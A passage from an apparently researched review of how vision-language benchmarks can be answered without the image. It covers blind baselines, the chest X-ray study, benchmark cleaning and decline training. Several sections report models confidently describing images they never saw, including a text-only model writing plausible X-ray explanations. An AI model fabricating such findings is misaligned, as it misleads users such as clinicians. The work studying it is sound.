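These figures are accuracies, while the 70% to 80% in *Mirage* are ratios, so they cannot be compared directly. Most of the questions have four options. If all of them did, the formula for s would imply that the models could answer about 56% of the AI2D questions and 35% of the MMMU questions from the text without guessing. As the flower question suggests, AI2D may be so easy to answer without the images because science diagrams often illustrate facts that textbooks also state in words.

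MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer when it was built, yet the three models in the table scored 45% to 50% on it without images. Newer models may contain more knowledge than the ones used for filtering, or their training data may have included the questions.

Other benchmarks depend much more on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gain from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains, including radiology, documents and video. It also reports that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions. That figure is hard to interpret because five independent random guesses at a four-option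 question include the right answer 76% of the time.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on three benchmarks, including POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. All seven models fell to near chance when the researchers removed the image completely, so the benchmarks look sound by this blind test.

The models did much better than chance, however, when most of the visual detail was gone. Deleting 75% of the image data lowered the POPE accuracy of two models by only about three points. When Lan and colleagues then blacked out just the object in question, Qwen3-VL-32B still said it was present in 90% of cases, compared with 96% for the original pictures. The black shape kept the object's outline, so "yes" was sometimes a reasonable answer. In a stricter test, they replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right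 answer was "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

The surroundings probably suggested the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. This cue is in the image, like the racket in VQA-CounterExamples, so a test with the image removed cannot detect it.

### The chest X-ray test

The most widely quoted result in *Mirage* comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat all the frontier models and scored more than ten percentage points higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

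The language model is unlikely to have memorized the test, because it came out about nine months before the benchmark. But it was later trained on the benchmark's training set, while the radiologists had no comparable practice. From that training it could learn which answers usually go with which questions and how the wrong options were typically worded. The question-only model for VQA had the same kind of advantage over people who answered without the image.

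The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA can be solved from its text. It doesn't show that the frontier models used the same patterns, or that a 3-billion-parameter model has more knowledge of chest X-rays than a radiologist. A useful comparison would be a vision-language model trained on the same 100,000 questions with the X-rays included. The difference in scores would show how much the images add when both models have learned the benchmark's text patterns.

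### Why training leaves room for blind answers

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training minimises a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The best model that ignores the image has an average loss of H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer given the question. The best model that uses the image has a loss of H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains given both. The difference is

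H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

which is the information the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose bananas are yellow in 90% of pictures and green in the rest. A model that ignores the picture and gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.33, while one that uses the picture to give the correct colour a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. If the two colours were equally common, the model that ignores the picture would have a loss of at least 0.69. The more predictable the answer is without the picture, the less a model can reduce its loss by using it.

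Training sets also rarely contain questions with missing or mismatched images, so models get little practice in declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model instead fills in the image that usually goes with such a question. To test a remedy, they paired each training question with the right image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, and trained models to decline unless the image was the right one.

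Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, it fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's. The method sometimes made models too cautious, and in four runs one model declined to answer questions about 3.5% to 25% of valid images. Still, developers can apparently remove most mirages without making a model worse at answering questions about real images, so a high mirage rate is weak evidence of poor vision.

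Ye and colleagues studied a later stage of training, in which a model receives a reward for each correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a grey rectangle, then tested it with the real diagrams. Its accuracy rose 12.5 points from 17.5%, about half the 23.8-point gain from training with the diagrams. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training without diagrams produced 78% of the gain from training with them. Much of the apparent improvement in vision after such training may therefore come from better reasoning or better use of the answer format.

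The result was different when the reward depended on the image. Ye and colleagues drew scenes with labelled points and asked questions such as what the horizontal position of the lowest point was. They paired scenes so that the same question had different answers. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on scenes with more points than it had trained on. Training with grey rectangles in place of the scenes gave almost none of this improvement, and replacing the test scenes with grey rectangles reduced accuracy to zero.

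### One process or two

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that mirages arise in two ways. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the text and ignores visual information. In the second, which they call a spurious image, the model forms an internal representation of an absent picture and answers from that. Better-written questions could prevent the first kind but might not affect the second.

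To look for signs of these processes, they examined models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input:

1. GPT-4o-mini rephrased each benchmark question four times without changing its meaning.
2. A vision-language model answered every version with and without the image.
3. The researchers labelled a response "mirage-like" if both answers were the same and their wording was very similar. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model, when it had no image, pointed out that it needed one. They set aside unclear cases.
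4. They looked for questions where one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another did not, and paired the two responses the model had given with the image.
5. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations.

The image and the meaning of the question are the same within each pair, so the topic alone cannot reveal the label. As a further check, the researchers trained a classifier on the words of the responses. The table shows accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score about 50.

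| Model and classifier input | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, activations | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, activations | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The activations predicted the label better than the words did in every case, but sometimes by only one to three points. A different probe, which used the change in activations when the researchers added the image, reached 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. However, the labels also came from comparing responses with and without the image, so the probe may only have detected that the two responses were different.

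The labels are also uncertain. A model that answers "yellow" when asked about a banana without the picture will give the same answer when shown a yellow banana, even if it uses the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a stand-in for something they cannot observe.

Their case for two processes rests on differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like responses required the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the text helps a model, using what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

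PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. So the text of a VQA-RAD question typically lowered the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer from this that the mirages on VQA-RAD came mostly from spurious images.

The agreement between responses may have a simpler explanation. Many VQA-RAD questions have yes/no answers, so two responses will often agree by chance, and both may repeat the wording of the question. If the two processes left different traces in the activations, the probes should also have become more accurate when the researchers separated questions that need the image from those that don't, but this did not help on MMMU-Pro or MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that models and people differ in which questions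 they need an image for. They describe the two processes as a hypothesis, and testing it would require experiments that change the activations directly. Ahmed and colleagues consider this hypothesis compatible with their own account, since ordinary training penalises neither process.

### What people have concluded from *Mirage*

Asadi and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from skilful inference without it. They do not claim that models never use images. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi described AI models as "very good at interpreting images" but also very good at convincing people. Hongye Zeng, a radiology AI researcher at UCLA who was not involved, called for tests that check whether a model is using the scan or just the clinical context.

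Press coverage went further, with The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* concluding that images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance. This doesn't follow, even apart from the problem of chance. A model might read every image perfectly and score 100% on a four-option test, then guess and score 25% without the images. Subtracting would attribute only 75% of its performance to the images, although it used them for every question. The questions a model can answer without images may overlap with those it answers by looking, and the two scores don't show how much.

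In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, took the study as evidence that the models don't understand the visual world. He predicted that many jobs requiring visual understanding would be safe from automation until researchers develop entirely new techniques. The blind scores cannot support such a conclusion, because they measure what a model does without an image. Images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 36 to 40 points on the three benchmarks in the table, so it must have extracted useful information from them. The experiments of Lan and colleagues, which alter the picture instead of removing it, are better suited to showing how detailed that information was.

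## Testing a benchmark for shortcuts and interpreting its scores

Testing a model without the images shows which questions it can already answer from the text. It does not show what a model could learn from patterns in the benchmark itself, as question-only models for VQA learned from its training questions. Many newer benchmarks have only a test set, with no training questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends training a model without images on part of the test set and testing it on the rest.

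### Training a blind model on the test set

The audit works as follows:

1. The researchers divide the questions at random into five equal parts.
2. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers in four of the parts, without any images.
3. The trained model answers the questions in the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. They start again from the untrained model with a different part held out, until every question has been held out once.

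Each question x has a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the blind model assigns to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's number is to the correct answer. If "2" is the answer to most counting questions, the model learns this from four parts of the data and answers "2" to counting questions in the fifth, so the questions whose answer is 2 get high bias scores.

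Averaging s(x) gives a score for the whole benchmark. Subtracting the same model's score before training leaves the part it gained by learning from the test set. The table shows both scores and the percentage of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without images. The GPT-4o figures are based on a different scoring rule, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
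|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench asks about sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about images. Both use question templates, and some answers are correct much more often than others. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that mention one.

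MMMU shows the opposite pattern. Qwen2-7B learned little from the other questions, yet GPT-4o answered more than half correctly without the images. A chemistry question reveals little about the answer to an art history question, but a model may know both answers from its general training. Brown and colleagues therefore attribute blind success on MMMU mostly to knowledge. They also found that LLaVA-OneVision's blind score on MMMU rises with the size of its language model, while its blind score on VSI-Bench stays flat. Neither result rules out the possibility that larger models also remember more test questions.

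The audit can also find weaknesses that an ordinary blind test misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar, which its designers filtered to require vision, and a similar 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised the MMStar score by 5.4 points and the VSI-Bench score by 13.6.

Models that never train on a benchmark's test answers may still train on questions from the same source. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other rooms, made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. By itself, the first gain might have suggested much better spatial understanding, although a gain nearly as large was possible from the text alone.

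The blind model could also learn facts about a particular room, since several questions may be about the same one. Keeping all the questions about a room in the same part of the data lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The gain on CV-Bench is less certain because it varied between about 13 and 18 points between runs. A small gain is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound, because a stronger model might find more patterns. No text-only audit can find cues that involve the image, such as the racket that predicts "tennis".

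### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

The simplest repair is to delete every question that models can answer without the image. DatologyAI (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, did this for 33 datasets to create DatBench. The company tested 27 models of up to about 10 billion parameters on the questions without the images. It deleted an open-ended question if any model answered it correctly, but required more correct answers to delete a question with few possible answers. In the group made up of VQA v2, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, the filter removed 72.07% of the questions.

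One of the questions that models answered correctly without the image is how often Mary writes the digit 2 when she writes the numbers from 1 to 30. Removing it does no harm, since nobody needs a picture to answer it. Another is "What color is the toilet?", with the answer "white". The answer is easy to guess, but the question is still a valid one about the picture. If the filter removes the questions about white toilets and keeps those about toilets of other colors, "white" is always wrong in the remaining toilet questions, and a model can score higher by avoiding it. The yes/no questions of VQA-CP had the same weakness.

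The share of deleted questions also overstates how much the text gives away. Suppose a benchmark asks "Is the dog asleep?" about one sleeping dog and one that is awake. If one model always guesses "yes" and another always guesses "no", a filter that needs only one right answer deletes both questions, although the wording favours neither answer. More generally, if M models guess independently among N options, the probability that at least one is right is

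1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

With three models, this is 58% for four options and 49% for five.

The calculation applies to B-Clean, a method that Asadi and colleagues propose in *Mirage*. They ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without images and deleted every question that at least one of them got right. This removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA. Lucky guesses alone would have removed fewer questions, but they could account for a large part of the deletions. The table shows percentage accuracy with images before and after the deletion.

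| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stays first on all three benchmarks, but the other two models swap places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues see this as a sign that answers from text had inflated the original rankings. The evidence is thin, because the new order depends on about five questions in MMMU-Pro and ten in MedXpertQA-MM.

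Scores on MicroVQA fall to around the chance level of 20%, but this doesn't show that the models can't interpret microscope images. The deletion keeps only questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. If a model still tends to give the same answer when it has the image, its score can drop below chance. Faulty questions also tend to remain, since a model is unlikely to guess an official answer that is wrong. DatologyAI discarded 24.3% of MMMU-Pro because of wrong answers, ambiguity or poor image resolution.

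Deleting questions that one model answers correctly without the image can also remove questions for which another model needed it. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and only 37 of these are among the 240 that remain. The other 604 were deleted, but GPT-5.1 answered only 456 questions correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of the deleted questions right with the image and wrong without it. These were deleted because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image.

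The result therefore depends on which models are used, and adding a fourth could only shrink the benchmark further. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

### Comparing the result with random deletion

Deleting questions that a blind model gets right is bound to lower that model's score. To test whether the choice of deleted questions has other effects, Brown and colleagues compared their repaired version of VSI-Bench with versions from which they had deleted the same number of questions at random.

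They wrote separate rules for each type of question. One rule, for instance, removed questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their category. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54.0%. The blind score of the LLaVA-Video model trained on template questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting questions at random left it at 12.4 on average.

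The comparison shows that the rules picked out questions for which video made less difference, but not that the model uses video any better on the rest. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right with or without the video and another 12 only with it, so that the gap in accuracy is 12 points. Deleting 30 of the 45 leaves 70 questions and widens the gap to about 17 points, although the model has not changed.

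The reported averages also imply that, on the questions the repair deleted, the model scored about 56% without video and 64% with it. Video still raised the score on those questions by almost nine points, about half as much as on the questions that remain.

The repair also changed the mix of questions. It removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions of VSI-Bench measure somewhat different things. Brown and colleagues released the new version as a separate test for this reason. They did not repeat the audit on the new version, although deleting questions can create new patterns in the answers.

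They also deleted 100 questions, chosen by bias score, from MMMU, where the audit had found little to learn. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B moved from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random deletions of 100 questions each, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so choosing the questions by bias score made no clear difference.

### Rewriting questions and pairing images

Rewriting a question can remove a shortcut without losing the topic, but it takes skilled writers, whereas deletion can be automated. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, used rewriting to create PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language. They regularly gave models the questions without the pictures, and reworded or removed those that the models could answer. They also gave models the picture and options from multiple-choice items without the question. If models were right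 more than about 60% of the time, the writers reviewed the item and could add more plausible wrong options or make it open-ended.

DatologyAI removed the answer options from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and used a language model to grade the free-form answers. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Part of the drop comes from no longer being able to guess or eliminate options, but producing an answer is also harder than recognising one.

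When a question can't be answered without its options, researchers can ask it several times with the options in rotated order and give credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always picks the third option then scores zero. Rotation doesn't stop a model from ruling out implausible options, since "driving a bus" is an unlikely activity for a dog in any position on the list.

Paired images address both elimination and knowledge shortcuts, because the same question has a different right answer for each image. VQA v2 used this design, though its pairs were imperfect and it scored each answer separately. The more recent NaturalBench groups two photographs with two questions, each of which has a different answer for each photograph. Benchmarks of minimal video pairs apply the idea to two nearly identical clips.

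Giving credit only when every answer in a group is correct makes guessing much less effective. Random guessing between two answers gets a whole pair right 25% of the time and a whole group of four right 6.25% of the time. As with VQA v2, it is hard to find a second image when the alternative answer is rare. Models can also still use visual shortcuts if the paired images differ in their backgrounds as well as in the relevant object.

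### Shortcuts in questions that have no answer

Because some models describe images they were never given, interest has grown in benchmarks that test whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the evidence. These benchmarks mix answerable and unanswerable questions. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, checked whether the question or the image alone is enough to tell if a question is answerable. They passed only the question or only the image through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained a small classifier on the model's activations.

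On the MM-UPD benchmark, the classifier that received only the question and its options was right 90.17% of the time overall and 99.84% on one subset. On another benchmark, TUBench, the classifier that received only the image was right 99.67% of the time on one subset. TUBench's designers made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, so a model could learn to decline whenever it saw a blank cell.

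Detecting the problem from text alone is sometimes reasonable. If none of the options fits the question, a careful reader can notice this without the picture. Text-only detection becomes a shortcut when researchers take the score as evidence that a model checked the picture and found something missing.

He and Chen built a new benchmark by generating 30,386 questions and removing those whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. A second model checked the unanswerable ones against the photographs, and 926 passed. After they added an equal number of answerable questions, the text-only classifier scored 48.22%, about chance. This was expected, since they had used such a classifier to choose the questions. A different model might still find cues in the wording.

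When simply asked these questions, eight open-weight models declined to answer only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether each question was answerable, they identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected about 23% of the answerable ones, so part of the improvement came from saying "no" more often. Testing a model with a prompt that invites it to decline therefore does not show how it will respond without that invitation.

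### From a high score to visual understanding

The inference from a high score to visual understanding depends on four premises, which need different experiments.

| Premise | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|
| The text alone is not enough for the score | Train a blind model on the benchmark's text and compare it with the model that has the images |
| The model's answers depend on the image | Swap the image for one with a different right answer and check that the model's answer changes to match |
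| They depend on the relevant part of the image | Change only the object in question and leave its surroundings alone |
| The questions represent the ability | Test the model on new objects, sources and wordings |

The first premise does not hold for ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, because a text-only model outscored every model that was given the X-rays. Even if a text-only model does badly on a benchmark, the other three premises are still unproven.

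The image swap is the most direct test of whether a model uses the image. Let A be the model's accuracy on the original images and B its accuracy on the swapped ones. As with the VQA v2 pairs, a model that repeats its answer can be right only once, so

share of questions with a changed answer ≥ A + B − 1

A model that scores 90% on the originals and 60% after the swap must have changed its answer on at least half of the questions. The swap also avoids a weakness of the blind test, which is that removing the image may change how a model responds, for instance by making it decline to answer.

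A model can give different answers to two pictures because their backgrounds differ. If one picture shows a dog asleep on a sofa and the other shows a dog awake in a park, a model could answer "Is the dog asleep?" from the background alone. A picture of the dog awake on the same sofa, either edited or newly taken, would show whether the model was relying on the dog or the background. Lan and colleagues ran a related test in which they replaced objects but kept the surroundings.

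A model that passes this test may still lack the general ability that the benchmark's name suggests. Only tests with new material can reveal such limits, as they did for GuessWhat?! and SIMMC.

### From a blind score to a model that does not see

A model that can solve a benchmark without the image may still use the image when one is available. Concluding that it doesn't requires showing that its blind score is better than both random guessing and the best constant answer, that it still relies on the text when it has the image, and that it fails when the text doesn't help.

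To test whether a model relies on the text, researchers can use images that contradict the answer the text suggests, such as a green banana. In tests of this kind, the models that Dancette and colleagues evaluated followed the skateboard rule even when it was wrong, but Srikanth and Rudinger's text-only model usually did not follow its cue.

A model that calls the green banana yellow may not have detected the colour. To check, researchers could enlarge the banana and ask again. If the answer changes to "green", the original error was at least partly perceptual. If it stays "yellow", they could ask the model to match the fruit to a colour patch, which removes the word "banana" from the question.

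Testing the last step of the inference, that the model would fail when the text is no help, requires questions that can't be answered from their wording. A model that does well on these uses the image, no matter how well it scores on other benchmarks without images. GPT-5.1 got 148 deleted MicroVQA questions right only with the image, which is already evidence against the simple version of the inference, although some of the changes from wrong to right may have been luck.

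### Evidence that current models use the image

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that recent models use visual input. Its 522 tasks test what people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Models write free-form answers, and a language model grades them against human-written criteria. People scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

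Without the images or videos, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks at least once in three tries, but only four on all three. If the tasks were yes/no questions and the model had guessed at random, it would have passed about one in seven of those 67 every time, or nine or ten tasks. Four is fewer than that, so there is little sign of a reliable text cue.

The blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information, which may have lowered the 6.6% result. In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, Guo and colleagues varied the number of video frames between 10 and 500, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher with the extra frames. The questions were the same, so the gain must have come from visual information.

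The model still failed nearly half the tasks. Claude Opus 5 sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models and attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something the scene only implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning. It worked from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so these categories are rough.

Tools that let a model inspect the picture more closely helped considerably. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running the model as an agent. It also produced far more reasoning, so better inspection may not explain the whole gain. Across four such combinations of model and software, errors from missing a decisive cue fell from 154 to 110. Errors from treating objects that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space hardly changed (from 102 to 101), perhaps because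 zooming in on a flat picture adds no information about depth.

When models can't answer a benchmark's questions well without the images or video, low scores with them can reveal weak vision. In *SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), models watch videos from smart glasses and answer multiple-choice questions about the wearer's position and route. GPT-5.2 scored 31.34% without the video, close to the 29.55% from always choosing the most common answer. With the video, it scored only 41.04%. On questions about the direction between the start and end of a route, it scored 25.78% with the video, no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.89% overall, compared with 91.55% for people.

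Models do better on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same prompt.

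Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The 96% to 98% accuracy includes text-only prompts, so accuracy on the visual ones is probably lower. If 40 of every 100 prompts tested visual perception and a model got three of the 100 wrong, about two of those mistakes would be on visual prompts, so its accuracy on them would be roughly 95%. A model that ignored the pictures would score far lower, unless the wording of the prompts revealed most of the answers.

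These results aren't typical of everyday pictures, because Kelly and colleagues built their prompts from ones that at least one of five models had failed. Guo and colleagues also made their test harder, by leaving out tasks that a closer look would settle immediately. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests that simpler kind of perception, with 2,876 questions on skills such as counting, reading text and tracking objects. It also finds that models are consistently weak on tasks that people find easy.
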